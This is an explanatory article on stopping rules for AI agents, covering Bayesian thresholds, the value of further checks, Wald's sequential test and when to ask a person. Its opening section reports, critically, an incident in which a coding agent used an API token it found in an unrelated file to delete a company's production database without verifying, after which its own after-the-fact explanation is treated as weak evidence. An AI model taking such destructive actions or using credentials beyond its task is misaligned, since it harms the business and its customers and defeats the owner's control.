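# Stopping rules for AI agents: when there is enough evidence to act

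## The decision to stop investigating, and a worked case

A stopping rule is used to decide whether to gather more evidence or stop, based on the evidence so far. Medical researchers use such rules to decide whether a trial can end early. An AI agent needs one too, because after every search, test or question it can either investigate further or act on what it has, and some actions are hard to undo.

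On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers never touch, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do this it used an API token, a string of characters that proves to an online service that the caller has permission, which it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains,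 but it turned out to allow any action on the account, including deletion. The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the volume was gone, along with the live database and the backups Railway kept there.

Crane then asked the agent why it had done this, and it wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying." It had assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It said it had not checked whether other environments shared the volume's ID, read Railway's documentation on the point, or asked Crane.

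When Crane wrote his post, he believed that three months of reservations were lost, and he was rebuilding them from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway also kept disaster backups offsite, and the data was later restored. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported that both Crane and Railway's chief executive said this happened about 30 minutes after the two made contact. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the customer is back "with all their data" and that deletions sent through the API can now be reversed for 48 hours, as deletions through the company's dashboard already could. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". The rental firms still had a Saturday when customers arrived for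 cars and there were no bookings on file. The recovery also doesn't justify the deletion, which should be judged by what the agent had checked when it sent the command.

### What the agent's confession is worth

Crane treats the reply as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing". In *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, Landymore calls Crane's account "not wholly reliable" because it depends so heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself.

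This wariness is warranted because a language model explains an earlier choice in a new computation, with the choice and its consequences already in the text before it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees that this new computation draws on whatever drove the original choice, so it may just build a plausible story from the outcome. In the PocketOS case, the text included the deletion of a database, a set of rules against destructive commands and the owner's request for a reason. Almost any writer given that text would produce the story "I guessed", whether or not it was true.

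One small experiment offers some support for this. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short handwritten texts to the ages and genders of their writers, then revealed the answers and asked for an explanation. The six were DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much older GPT-4o, most of them now superseded. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping far more often than the others, in 68 of 114 explanations. With no hints about where the texts came from, it was also the least accurate of the six (23 per cent, where blind guessing gives 33) and the most confident (88 per cent on average). This shows that a model can readily acknowledge stereotyping and still judge poorly, but three texts on one topic are too few to establish how common that is.

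Such explanations still have some value. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, some very small and the strongest since superseded. They gave a second model each model's answer to a question, with or without its explanation, and had it predict how the first would answer a slightly altered version. Seeing the explanation closed 11 to 37 per cent of the gap between the second model's accuracy without it and perfect accuracy. But in 5 to 15 per cent of cases the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. The questions were two-way classifications, such as whether a patient has heart disease, so the figures may not carry over to an agent explaining an action.

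So the confession is weak evidence about motive. But much of it is about what the agent did, such as whether it looked up the volume's ID before deleting it, and a log of its commands would show that without relying on the agent's account. These facts are more useful for a stopping rule, since a rule can require a check even if no one knows why an agent would skip it.

### What ends an agent's run

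Here, an agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it the task. The model replies either with plain text or with a request to use a tool, such as a search, a shell command or a call to an outside service. If the reply contains a request, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes this loop as running until "a real stopping point", which the company's software kit for building agents defines as the moment the model returns a final output.

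Anthropic documents much the same design, using the example of a run in which Claude repairs failing tests. Claude uses tools in each of the first three turns, editing a file and rerunning the tests in the third. In the fourth, it sends a message with no tool request, which ends the run. A developer can cap the number of turns or the money spent, and a cap of two turns would have stopped this run before the edit. Without a cap, the loop continues until the model finishes on its own. Anthropic also lists other ways a run can end, including a refusal by the model, a limit on output length and an execution error.

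Nothing in this loop measures evidence. The run ends when the model stops calling tools, regardless of how much evidence it has gathered.

At PocketOS, too, the moment that mattered came before the end of the run. The agent's limited investigation ended when it sent the delete command, which a bare loop carries out like any other tool call, such as a request to read a file. A rule that only governs when the run may finish would have applied too late. The rule has to apply before the consequential action. The harness can ensure this, for instance by pausing the run until a person approves, and a stopping rule applied by the harness in this way is an enforced rule. The alternative is to write the rule into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. PocketOS had instructions of that sort, which Crane complains are "advisory, not enforcing".

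### Stopping to act, to ask or to give up

An agent can stop investigating too early or too late. Premature commitment means settling on an answer or action before the evidence warrants it, and researchers have measured it in experiments on language-model agents. Over-persistence means continuing to search or try after the evidence already calls for stopping. Premature commitment can cause newsworthy damage, such as a deleted database. Over-persistence is less visible, since an agent that runs thirty searches to confirm what the third one established only adds expense and delay. For a given set of checks, a rule that reduces one error generally increases the other. For example, an agent that never deletes anything will never delete a live database, but it also can't clear out old storage.

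At PocketOS, the agent could have stopped to ask Crane instead of deleting the volume or searching further. He knew what the volume held, or could have found out, and one question to him might have been more useful than a dozen automated checks. If no credential the agent was entitled to use would work in staging, the task could not be done, and the agent should have stopped and reported the obstacle.

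The agent needs different evidence for each way of stopping. It must be nearly sure that the volume is expendable before deleting it. It need only recognise that it is unsure, and that the answer matters enough to interrupt someone, before asking a question. It needs grounds to believe that no permitted route to the goal remains before giving up, and it can reach that conclusion too early as well. In the basic loop, a closing message ends the run whether it contains a success, a question or an admission of failure. A developer who wants to know how often an agent stops for each reason therefore has to have the harness record it.

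### The parts of a stopping rule

A stopping rule may use only what the agent has seen so far. "Stop after three checks" and "stop at the first sign of use" both meet this requirement. "Stop after the last check that would give the agent new information" does not, because the agent would have to know the results of checks it has not run.

A complete stopping rule for a consequential action has three parts, which people often confuse. The threshold is how certain the agent must be before it may act. Its level depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much time and resources another check would take. The minimum evidence requirement lists the checks the agent must complete or the proofs it must obtain before acting, however certain it is. The cap is the maximum number of steps, tool calls or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) the agent may use before it must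 stop.

A threshold alone would let an agent act on a strong hunch. The minimum evidence requirement prevents that, and it can also include checks that don't affect whether the hunch is right. For example, a tested backup in another location doesn't make a volume more likely to be unused, but it makes a mistaken deletion recoverable. The cap limits the resources the search may use and provides no evidence about the volume, so an agent that reaches the cap before meeting the threshold should ask or give up rather than delete.

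### The storage volume

To apply the threshold, the agent needs a way to work out how sure it should be. A simplified case similar to PocketOS shows the arithmetic. An agent has found a storage volume and must decide whether it is unused and may be deleted. The two hypotheses are that the volume is unused and that it is in use. The agent can run checks, such as looking for recent reads and writes, a running service attached to the volume, or a mention of its ID in the configuration files. Each check returns either "no sign of use" (a clear report) or "sign of use".

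If the volume is unused, a check gives a clear report with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2, it instead finds something misleading, such as an old configuration file that still mentions the volume. If the volume is in use, a check fails to detect that and gives a clear report with probability 0.2.

Suppose the agent's prior, the probability it gives to "unused" before any check, is one half. The arithmetic is easier with odds, which are the probability that the volume is unused divided by the probability that it is in use. A prior of one half means odds of 1 to 1.

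How far a report should move the odds depends on its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the report is if the volume is unused than if it is in use. For a clear report the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. For a sign of use it is 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a very simple form:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

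In the more familiar version of the rule, the probability of "unused" after a report is its prior probability times the probability of the report if "unused" is true, divided by the overall probability of the report. The formula for "in use" has the same form. Dividing one formula by the other cancels the awkward term, the overall probability of the report, and leaves the line above.

We can picture 10,000 volumes, half of them in use, and follow the ones whose checks keep coming back clear.

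| Clear reports in a row | Unused volumes remaining | In-use volumes remaining | Odds that the volume is unused | Probability that it is unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 3,200 | 200 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| 3 | 2,560 | 40 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 4 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |

A threshold of 95 per cent, chosen only for illustration, corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Two clear reports leave the odds just short of that, and a third raises them above it. A threshold of 99 per cent corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 and requires a fourth clear report.

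Only 2,048 of the 5,000 unused volumes get through four checks without a false alarm, so an agent that required all four reports to be clear would leave most of the unused volumes alone. Under Bayes' rule, a sign of use divides the odds by 4, which cancels exactly one clear report, whichever comes first. The agent therefore doesn't need an unbroken run of clear reports. Four clear reports and one sign of use leave the odds at 64 to 1, the same as three clear reports alone.

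The even prior was chosen for convenience, and it probably overstates the chance that a volume in a working business's account is unused. If only one volume in 17 is unused, the odds start at 1 to 16. Two clear reports then bring the agent to even odds, and four bring it to 16 to 1, which is still below both thresholds above. An agent that runs no checks stays at its prior.

The arithmetic also assumes that the agent knows how reliable its checks are, though in practice it would have to estimate this from past cases. It further assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that if the agent already knew whether the volume was in use, the result of one check would not help it predict the result of the next. If two checks read the same access log, the second clear report should multiply the odds by less than 4, and perhaps should not change them at all.

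## How sure the agent must be: the costs of a mistake and of one more check

People use a 95 per cent threshold mostly out of habit. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, complained that statisticians regard 5 and 95 per cent with "superstitious awe". An agent can instead derive its threshold from how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

With the storage volume, the agent can make two mistakes. If it deletes a volume that is in use, it causes a loss L₁. If it leaves an unused volume in place, it causes a loss L₂, mainly the cost of storing something nobody needs. Let p be the probability that the volume is unused. Deleting then has an expected loss of (1 − p)L₁, and leaving the volume alone has an expected loss of pL₂. Deleting is at least as good when

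$$(1-p)L_1 \le pL_2, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p \ge \frac{L_1}{L_1+L_2}$$

In terms of odds, the agent needs at least L₁ to L₂.

Suppose wrongly deleting a volume has a loss of 99 and leaving an unused one in place has a loss of 1, in any unit. The threshold for deleting is then a 0.99 probability that the volume is unused, or odds of 99 to 1. After three clear reports, the odds are 64 to 1. Deleting the volume has an expected loss of 1.52 and leaving it has one of 0.985, so the agent should leave it. A fourth clear report raises the odds to 256 to 1. The expected loss is then 0.385 for deleting and 0.996 for leaving, so the agent should delete the volume.

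Nobody can precisely estimate the loss from deleting a production database, but the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, and even a large error in that ratio does limited harm. If the loss from a wrong deletion is actually 990, the agent needs five clear reports instead of four, because each report multiplies the odds by 4. Misidentifying what is at stake is a bigger danger. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had taken the volume for a staging volume, and an agent that believes this will estimate the loss from a wrong deletion as close to zero.

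### What the next check is worth

If the agent has to choose now, the threshold determines which action is better. Whether it should choose now depends on the benefits and drawbacks of another check.

Raiffa and Schlaifer call this kind of calculation preposterior analysis, because the agent estimates a check's value before running it. For each result the check might return, the agent works out which action it would take and the expected loss from that action. It then averages those losses, weighting each by the probability of the result.

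At odds of 64 to 1, an agent that stops will leave the volume alone, with an expected loss of 0.985. If it runs another check, the report comes back clear with probability 0.7908. The odds rise to 256 to 1 and the agent deletes, with an expected loss of 0.3852. With probability 0.2092 the check finds a sign of use. The odds then fall to 16 to 1 and the agent leaves the volume, with an expected loss of 0.9412. The average is

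$$0.7908 \times 0.3852 + 0.2092 \times 0.9412 \approx 0.502$$

The check therefore lowers the expected loss by 0.483, and the agent should run it if it costs less than that.

Another check can be worth running even after the agent has passed the threshold. At 256 to 1, the agent would delete the volume rather than leave it, but a sign of use would bring the odds back to 64 to 1, and the agent would then leave it. By the same calculation, a fifth check is worth 0.109. If the check costs less than that, the agent should run it before deleting the volume.

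QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, a lecture with code, gives an example where this gap is wide. Both mistakes cost 25, so the break-even probability is one half. But when each observation costs 1.25, the best policy is to keep observing while the probability is between 0.256 and 0.794. Doubling the cost of an observation leads to earlier decisions and more mistakes.

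The value of any check also has an upper limit. The expected loss from stopping is greatest at the threshold, where it equals L₁L₂/(L₁ + L₂), or 0.99 for the volume. Even a perfect check can't save more than that, so QuantEcon concludes that no observation is worth making if it adds that much loss or more.

### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

Now suppose the agent is at even odds and hasn't run any checks. If it stops, it leaves the volume, with an expected loss of 0.5. One clear report would raise the odds only to 4 to 1, far below 99 to 1, and a sign of use would lower them to 1 to 4. Neither result would change the agent's decision to leave the volume, so a single check is worth nothing.

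An agent that only considers whether the next check alone is worth making will therefore never start checking. Looking two or three checks ahead doesn't help, because even three clear reports would leave it short of the threshold.

But suppose the agent plans four checks and deletes a volume only if all four come back clear. Of the 10,000 volumes in the earlier table, it would wrongly delete 8, at a cost of 99 each, and leave 2,952 unused ones in place, at a cost of 1 each. The total cost is 3,744, or 0.374 per volume. The plan saves about 0.126 per volume, even though the first check alone would save nothing. Because the agent can stop checking at the first sign of use, it runs 2.1 checks per volume on average. The plan is therefore worthwhile if each check costs less than about 0.06.

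The remedy is to work backwards from the end, a method called backward induction. At the last point where the agent could run a check, it has only one step left to consider, so the one-step calculation is correct there. The agent uses that answer to value the check before it, and so on back to the start. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses the whole procedure in one line. Let V(p) be the lowest expected loss the agent can achieve from probability p, including what it will spend on checks, and let c be the price of one check:

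$$V(p) = \min\{(1-p)L_1,\; pL_2,\; c + \mathbb{E}[V(p')]\}$$

The three terms are the expected losses from deleting, leaving the volume and checking again. In the last term, p′ is the probability after the next report, and 𝔼 averages over the possible reports. The one-step method goes wrong by assuming that the agent must stop after the next report, whereas the Bellman equation allows for further checks.

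For the volume, with checks at 0.05 each and a cap of four, working backwards gives these figures:

| Clear reports so far, with no sign of use | Odds that the volume is unused | Expected loss if the agent stops | Expected loss if it checks again and continues with the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.479 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.800 | 0.659 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.941 | 0.660 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.985 | 0.552 |
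| 4 | 256 to 1 | 0.385 (delete) | cap reached |

For example, the agent calculates the third row from the 0.552 in the row below. At 16 to 1, the next report is clear with probability 0.765, which leads to that expected loss of 0.552. Otherwise the odds fall to 4 to 1, and the one remaining check can't raise them to the threshold, so the agent leaves the volume alone at an expected loss of 0.8. Weighting the two losses by their probabilities and adding 0.05 for the check gives 0.660, which is lower than the 0.941 from stopping.

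The loss from stopping rises over the first three reports, even though the evidence is improving. If the agent stopped then, it would still leave the volume alone, and each clear report makes that more likely to be a mistake.

Without the cap, the best rule at this price is to delete the volume once the odds reach 1,024 to 1, leave it once they fall to 1 to 4, and keep checking in between. These boundaries are fixed, like those in Wald's sequential test. The expected total falls to 0.349.

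This calculation is easy because the agent has one kind of check and two hypotheses. A real agent has many possible checks that differ in cost and reliability, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly. When the full calculation is impractical, a developer can at least estimate the expected cost of a few complete plans, such as "four checks, then delete if all are clear", instead of evaluating single checks.

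The theory behind this dates from the 1940s. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied a decision-maker who at each stage can either act or make another observation at a cost. They gave explicit solutions for two actions when the observations are random and each has the same cost. QuantEcon credits them with using backward induction before Bellman developed his methods. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, put the losses from wrong final decisions and the cost of experimenting into one general framework. He noted that until about ten years earlier, statistical theory had assumed, apart from a few scattered results, that an experiment happens in a single stage.

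Wald also explained why one might take several observations at once instead of waiting for each result. In agriculture, an observation can take so long that a one-at-a-time experiment would finish too late to be useful. An agent faces a milder version of this choice. If it sends all four checks together, it always runs four instead of 2.1 on average, but it waits only as long as the slowest one takes.

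### When free evidence is worth having

If checks cost nothing, should the agent ever decline one? The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under standard assumptions, free evidence never lowers expected utility. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof. Write g(k, j) for the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of action j given that result. An agent that sees the result first can choose the best action for each k, while an agent that doesn't must choose one action for all of them:

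$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

The left side can't be smaller, because the informed agent could choose the same action whatever the result. The two sides are equal when one action is best for every result, as with the single check at even odds. Skyrms also found a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and another in Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

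An agent can easily break some of the theorem's conditions. One is that the check must not change what it is checking. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, says he is certain it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Detaching a storage volume to see whether anything breaks violates the same condition.

The agent must also be certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly and then choose the best action. That is a strong assumption for a language model, which might misread a report or take a result from staging as evidence about production, so more evidence could lead it to a worse decision.

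Other failures depend on the theory of choice or on other people. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list several, including Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 result that information can reduce welfare when other people respond to someone's acquiring it. The theorem also requires that the agent's choice carry no information about the state of the world. Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem to show what happens when it does. In that problem, a good predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. Evidential decision theory values an action by what it indicates. Someone who follows it would turn down a free look inside the box, because after looking they would take both boxes, which is a sign that the million isn't there.

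*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) covers agents that have a range of probabilities instead of a single one and choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. For these agents, free information can have negative value, but only if they are forced to act on it. A developer who makes an agent respond to every report in a prescribed way may remove the protection that comes from being free to ignore information.

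Where the conditions hold, the only good reason to skip a check is its price in money, time or somebody's attention.

### Mistakes that can be undone, and people who can be asked

Being able to undo a mistake lowers its expected loss. Suppose that people notice nine out of ten wrong deletions within an undo window like Railway's 48 hours, and that the loss is only 1 when a deletion is undone. The expected loss from a wrong deletion falls from 99 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.8. The agent then needs odds of only 10.8 to 1 that deleting is right, and two clear reports are enough. Most of the remaining expected loss comes from the one in ten wrong deletions that people don't notice in time.

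Holding back is usually reversible, since a volume the agent leaves today can be deleted next month. So L₂ should cover only the cost of waiting until someone looks at the volume again, because a higher L₂ would make the agent delete too readily. If the cost of 1 stands for a year's storage and someone will review the volume in a month, L₂ is about one twelfth. The agent then needs odds of 1,188 to 1, which takes six clear reports.

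The agent can also ask a person. If the owner is certain to know whether the volume is in use, an answer removes the whole expected loss. At even odds, a question is worth up to 0.5, while the four-check plan is worth 0.126 before subtracting the cost of the checks. If each check costs 0.05 and there is no limit on their number, asking at once is better than relying on checks alone when the question costs less than 0.349. Combining checks with a question may be better still. If a question costs 0.34, the agent can run one check and ask only if it comes back clear, for an expected total cost of 0.32.

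This assumes the owner is always available, which is often untrue. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model an agent that lacks a fact it needs, such as a purchasing agent that doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. The agent can search the company's records, which may not contain the fact, or send a question to a person who checks for messages only some of the time. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer, so the number of failures sums up everything the agent has learned from searching.

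For an agent with nothing else to do, the best policy has two thresholds on that number. Before asking, the agent searches until it reaches one threshold and then sends its question. The other threshold applies after it has asked, when it can go on searching while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. It should do so as long as

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

Here q(k) is the probability that the next search succeeds after k failures, and c is the cost of that search. A successful search saves the person's time in answering, η, and the expected cost of waiting for them, w/a, where w is the cost of waiting one period and a is the probability that the person is available in any period.

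In Wang and colleagues' example, the records contain the fact with probability 0.6, and if it is there, each search has a 0.5 chance of finding it. The person the agent can ask is available in half of all periods. Each period of delay costs 1, an answer from the person costs 1, and each search costs 0.1. The first search has a 30 per cent chance of success, and a search after five failures has about a 2 per cent chance. Once the agent has asked the person, it should keep searching until five searches have failed.

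The threshold before asking depends on the fee for interrupting the person. If the fee is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. At a fee of 3 it should ask after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six. So the threshold before asking can be higher or lower than the threshold after asking. A successful search saves the fee only if the agent has not yet asked.

An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, because the person can answer while the agent gets on with the rest of the task. In one of the paper's examples, the probability that the person has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when one unit of work is added. An agent that asks more often therefore isn't necessarily worse. But when several agents share a person, each question also delays the others, and Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based on one task alone will always put the right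 question first.

The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the agent knows all these probabilities. It also leaves out the option of guessing and carrying on, which is how the agent failed at PocketOS. An agent can use the two thresholds to decide when to stop looking for a fact, but it still needs to apply the loss-based threshold before it deletes anything.

### Giving a model the probabilities

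A language model could in principle do these calculations itself if it had the inputs. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested this in *Calibrate-Then-Act* with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that newer Qwen models have superseded. They told the model the cost of exploring and, in some conditions, also gave it prior probabilities for what it didn't know.

Their simplest task has three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The model can open a box to check it, which multiplies its eventual reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1, or commit to a box and finish. Even a check that finds the prize leaves a reward no greater than the discount factor. The best policy is therefore to commit once a box's probability of holding the prize exceeds that factor, and otherwise to check the most likely box.

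With the priors, the model followed the best policy in 94 per cent of 100 games, up from 23 per cent without them. Its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the best possible 0.649. The priors helped much less when the model did not reason in writing before acting, raising how often it followed the best policy only from 11 to 20 per cent. In one such game, it began by checking a box with a 4 per cent chance of holding the prize.

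The jump from 23 to 94 per cent overstates how badly the model reasoned without help, because the best policy depends on numbers it didn't have. In a transcript from Ding and colleagues, the uninformed model treated the boxes as equally likely and sensibly compared guessing with checking. The result is good evidence that a small model can use the right probabilities when given them.

In more realistic tasks, those probabilities have to be estimated, and the gains were smaller. One task used 1,000 factual questions, which the model could answer from memory or after retrieving a document, with a penalty for retrieval. Its stated confidence was nearly useless at first, differing from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues rescaled it using the model's record on other questions, which cut the gap to about 3 points. They then told the model its estimated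 chance of being right with and without the document. The average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293, although the model became much better at retrieving when the penalty was low and answering directly when it was high.

The other task was to read a data file whose format the model didn't know. The model could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code and see what happened, and either action reduced the reward for a correct answer. When the researchers trained the model on this reward by reinforcement learning, it learned to run a test first every time, regardless of which action reduced the reward more. Another version also received estimates of the format, which a small separate program had inferred from the file's name. That version varied its approach with the size of the reductions and earned a reward of 0.268, against 0.259 for the first. The improvement was statistically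 significant in the two settings where running code reduced the reward least, and absent in the other two.

When the researchers corrupted 40 per cent of the estimates, the reward fell to 0.251, below the model's reward after training with no estimates. When the estimates were 95 per cent confident in a wrong answer, it fell to 0.203. In all three tasks, the only penalty for a wrong answer was receiving no reward. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether a model given the right numbers would hold back from an action whose failure would do 99 times as much harm as waiting.

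## Adding up evidence until a boundary is crossed

Without a cap, the rule with the lowest expected loss for the storage volume stops at two fixed boundaries, but finding them requires a prior, the loss from each of the two mistakes, and the loss from each check. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that also stops at two fixed boundaries but needs none of those figures. A developer only has to know how reliable the checks are and decide how often the agent may make each mistake. In a second article that year, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald wrote that the investigator is "at liberty to decide what risks of wrong decisions he can ...".

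### How the test works

The sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, here that the volume is in use and that it is unused. The developer sets a target probability for each of two errors. The first, α, is the probability that the test result is "unused" when the volume is in use, which leads to a wrong deletion. The second, β, is the probability that the result is "in use" when the volume is unused.

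The agent keeps a running total that starts at zero. After each check it adds the logarithm of the report's likelihood ratio, so the total after n checks is

$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(\text{report}_i \mid \text{unused})}{P(\text{report}_i \mid \text{in use})}$$

The logarithms turn the repeated multiplication of odds into addition. The agent then compares the total with two boundaries:

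- If the total is at least log((1−β)/α), it stops and concludes that the volume is unused.
- If the total is at most log(β/(1−α)), it stops and concludes that the volume is in use.
- Otherwise it runs another check.

The test has no preset number of checks, but it does end. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves that the probability that the test is still running after n checks shrinks exponentially as n grows.

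### Why the boundaries limit the errors

Suppose the agent concludes "unused" whenever the likelihood ratio reaches some number B. Any sequence of reports that ends this way is at least B times as probable if the volume is unused as if it is in use. Adding up all such sequences, the test is at least B times as likely to conclude "unused" about an unused volume as about one in use. If α′ and β′ are the error rates the test really has, then

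$$1-\beta' \ge B\,\alpha', \quad \text{so} \quad \alpha' \le \frac{1-\beta'}{B}$$

The same reasoning at a lower boundary A gives β′ ≤ A(1 − α′). Wald set his boundaries by treating both inequalities as equalities and solving for A and B.

They are approximate because the ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it, but this can raise the error rates only slightly. With both targets at 5 per cent, neither actual error rate can exceed 5.3 per cent, and their sum can't exceed 10 per cent. A developer who wants a strict limit on wrong deletions can set B to 1/α, which is 20 here instead of 19.

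### The storage volume with 5 per cent errors

With α and β both at 0.05, the likelihood ratio has to reach 0.95/0.05 = 19 in favour of one hypothesis or the other. Since a sign of use cancels a clear report, the ratio depends only on how far one kind of report leads the other. A lead of two gives a ratio of only 16, and a lead of three gives 64. The agent therefore deletes the volume once clear reports are three ahead, and leaves it once signs of use are three ahead.

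The MIT notes solve this kind of case exactly. The error rate in each direction is 1/(1 + 64), or 1/65, about 1.5 per cent. By Wald's identity, the expected total at stopping equals the expected number of observations times the expected contribution of each. A check moves the lead towards the truth with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, an average gain of 0.6. The test finishes three ahead in 64 cases out of 65 and three behind in the other, so the average final lead is 2.91. Dividing 2.91 by 0.6 gives an average of 4.85 checks.

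The alternative is to run a fixed number of checks and follow the majority.

| Rule | Average number of checks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at a lead of two | 2.94 | 5.9% |
| Stop at a lead of three | 4.85 | 1.5% |
| Always run 5 checks | 5 | 5.8% |
| Always run 7 checks | 7 | 3.3% |
| Always run 9 checks | 9 | 2.0% |
| Always run 11 checks | 11 | 1.2% |

A fixed plan needs seven checks to bring its error rate below 5 per cent, and eleven to match the sequential test's 1.5 per cent. The sequential test needs far fewer checks on average because 52 per cent of its runs end after three. However, 11 per cent of runs take more than seven checks, and 2.5 per cent take more than eleven.

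The developer set a target error rate of 5 per cent, but the actual rate is 1.5 per cent because of overshoot, the amount by which the ratio passes the boundary. Here the ratio jumps from 16 to 64, and the boundary is 19. The extra accuracy requires more checks, an average of 4.85 instead of the 3.2 predicted by Wald's formula, which ignores overshoot. Weaker checks would move the ratio in smaller steps and bring the actual error rate closer to the target, but the agent would need more of them.

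α is the share of in-use volumes that the agent deletes, which can differ greatly from the share of its deletions that are wrong. Suppose 1,000 of 17,000 volumes are unused. The test deletes about 985 of those, but it also deletes 1/65 of the 16,000 volumes in use, which is 246, so about one deletion in five destroys a volume in use. To be 95 per cent sure of each deletion, the agent has to include the prior. The odds that a volume is unused start at 1 to 16 and must reach 19 to 1, so the likelihood ratio has to be at least 19 × 16 = 304, which takes a lead of five.

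Equal targets of 5 per cent also don't reflect the losses. When each check adds a loss of 0.05, the rule with the lowest expected loss has boundaries at 1,024 to 1 and 1 to 4. This is the same test, but it requires a lead of five to delete a volume and a lead of one to leave it. It deletes one in-use volume in 1,365 and leaves a quarter of the unused ones in place. That imbalance is appropriate when the loss from a wrong deletion is 99 times the loss from a wasted volume, but a developer who picks round numbers for α and β is unlikely to arrive at it.

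### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test whose two error rates are no higher than those of the sequential probability ratio test needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The MIT notes call this "unexpectedly strong", because one might have expected some test to use fewer observations under one hypothesis by using more under the other. According to *Sequential probability ratio test* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the test needs at most half as many observations as a fixed-sample test in many cases, and the 4.85 checks against 11 are consistent with that.

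The theorem requires both hypotheses to be simple, meaning that each one specifies the exact probability of every possible report. The observations must be independent and come from the same distribution, and the agent must know that distribution under each hypothesis. The guarantee applies to the average number of reports, so a particular run may still be long. It also applies only in comparison with tests that match the actual error rates. Stopping at a lead of three uses the fewest reports on average to get both error rates down to 1.5 per cent, but another rule may meet a target of 5 per cent with fewer.

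### When "in use" can mean many things

"In use" is a composite hypothesis: it covers many cases with different probabilities of a clear check. A busy production database is in use, and so is a volume that an accounting job reads once a month. Suppose checks on the monthly volume come back clear half the time instead of a fifth of the time. The lead is then equally likely to move either way, so the agent deletes half of such volumes. It also needs nine checks on average to decide, more than the fixed plan of seven.

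The straightforward fix for the wrong deletions is to define "in use" by the least visible use worth protecting. If that is the monthly job, a clear report multiplies the ratio by only 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the agent needs seven clear reports in a row instead of three. Volumes in heavier use are even safer, because their checks come back clear less often.

To limit long runs, J. Kiefer and L. Weiss asked which test minimizes the largest expected number of observations across all cases, including those in between. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, G. Lorden answered with a pair of tests that run side by side, a solution that becomes exact as the error targets shrink. The agent adds a middle hypothesis, for instance that checks come back clear half the time. It stops and concludes "unused" if the evidence favours the middle hypothesis over "in use" by 20 to 1, or "in use" if the evidence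 favours the middle hypothesis over "unused" by the same ratio. Each test is one-sided, and the ratio it tracks is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true.

For the storage volume, this pair needs 7.2 checks on average in the half-visible case, down from nine, and never more than eleven. On volumes that fit the original hypotheses, it needs an average of 5.3 checks instead of 4.85, with an error rate of 1.8 per cent. But the agent still deletes half of the half-visible volumes.

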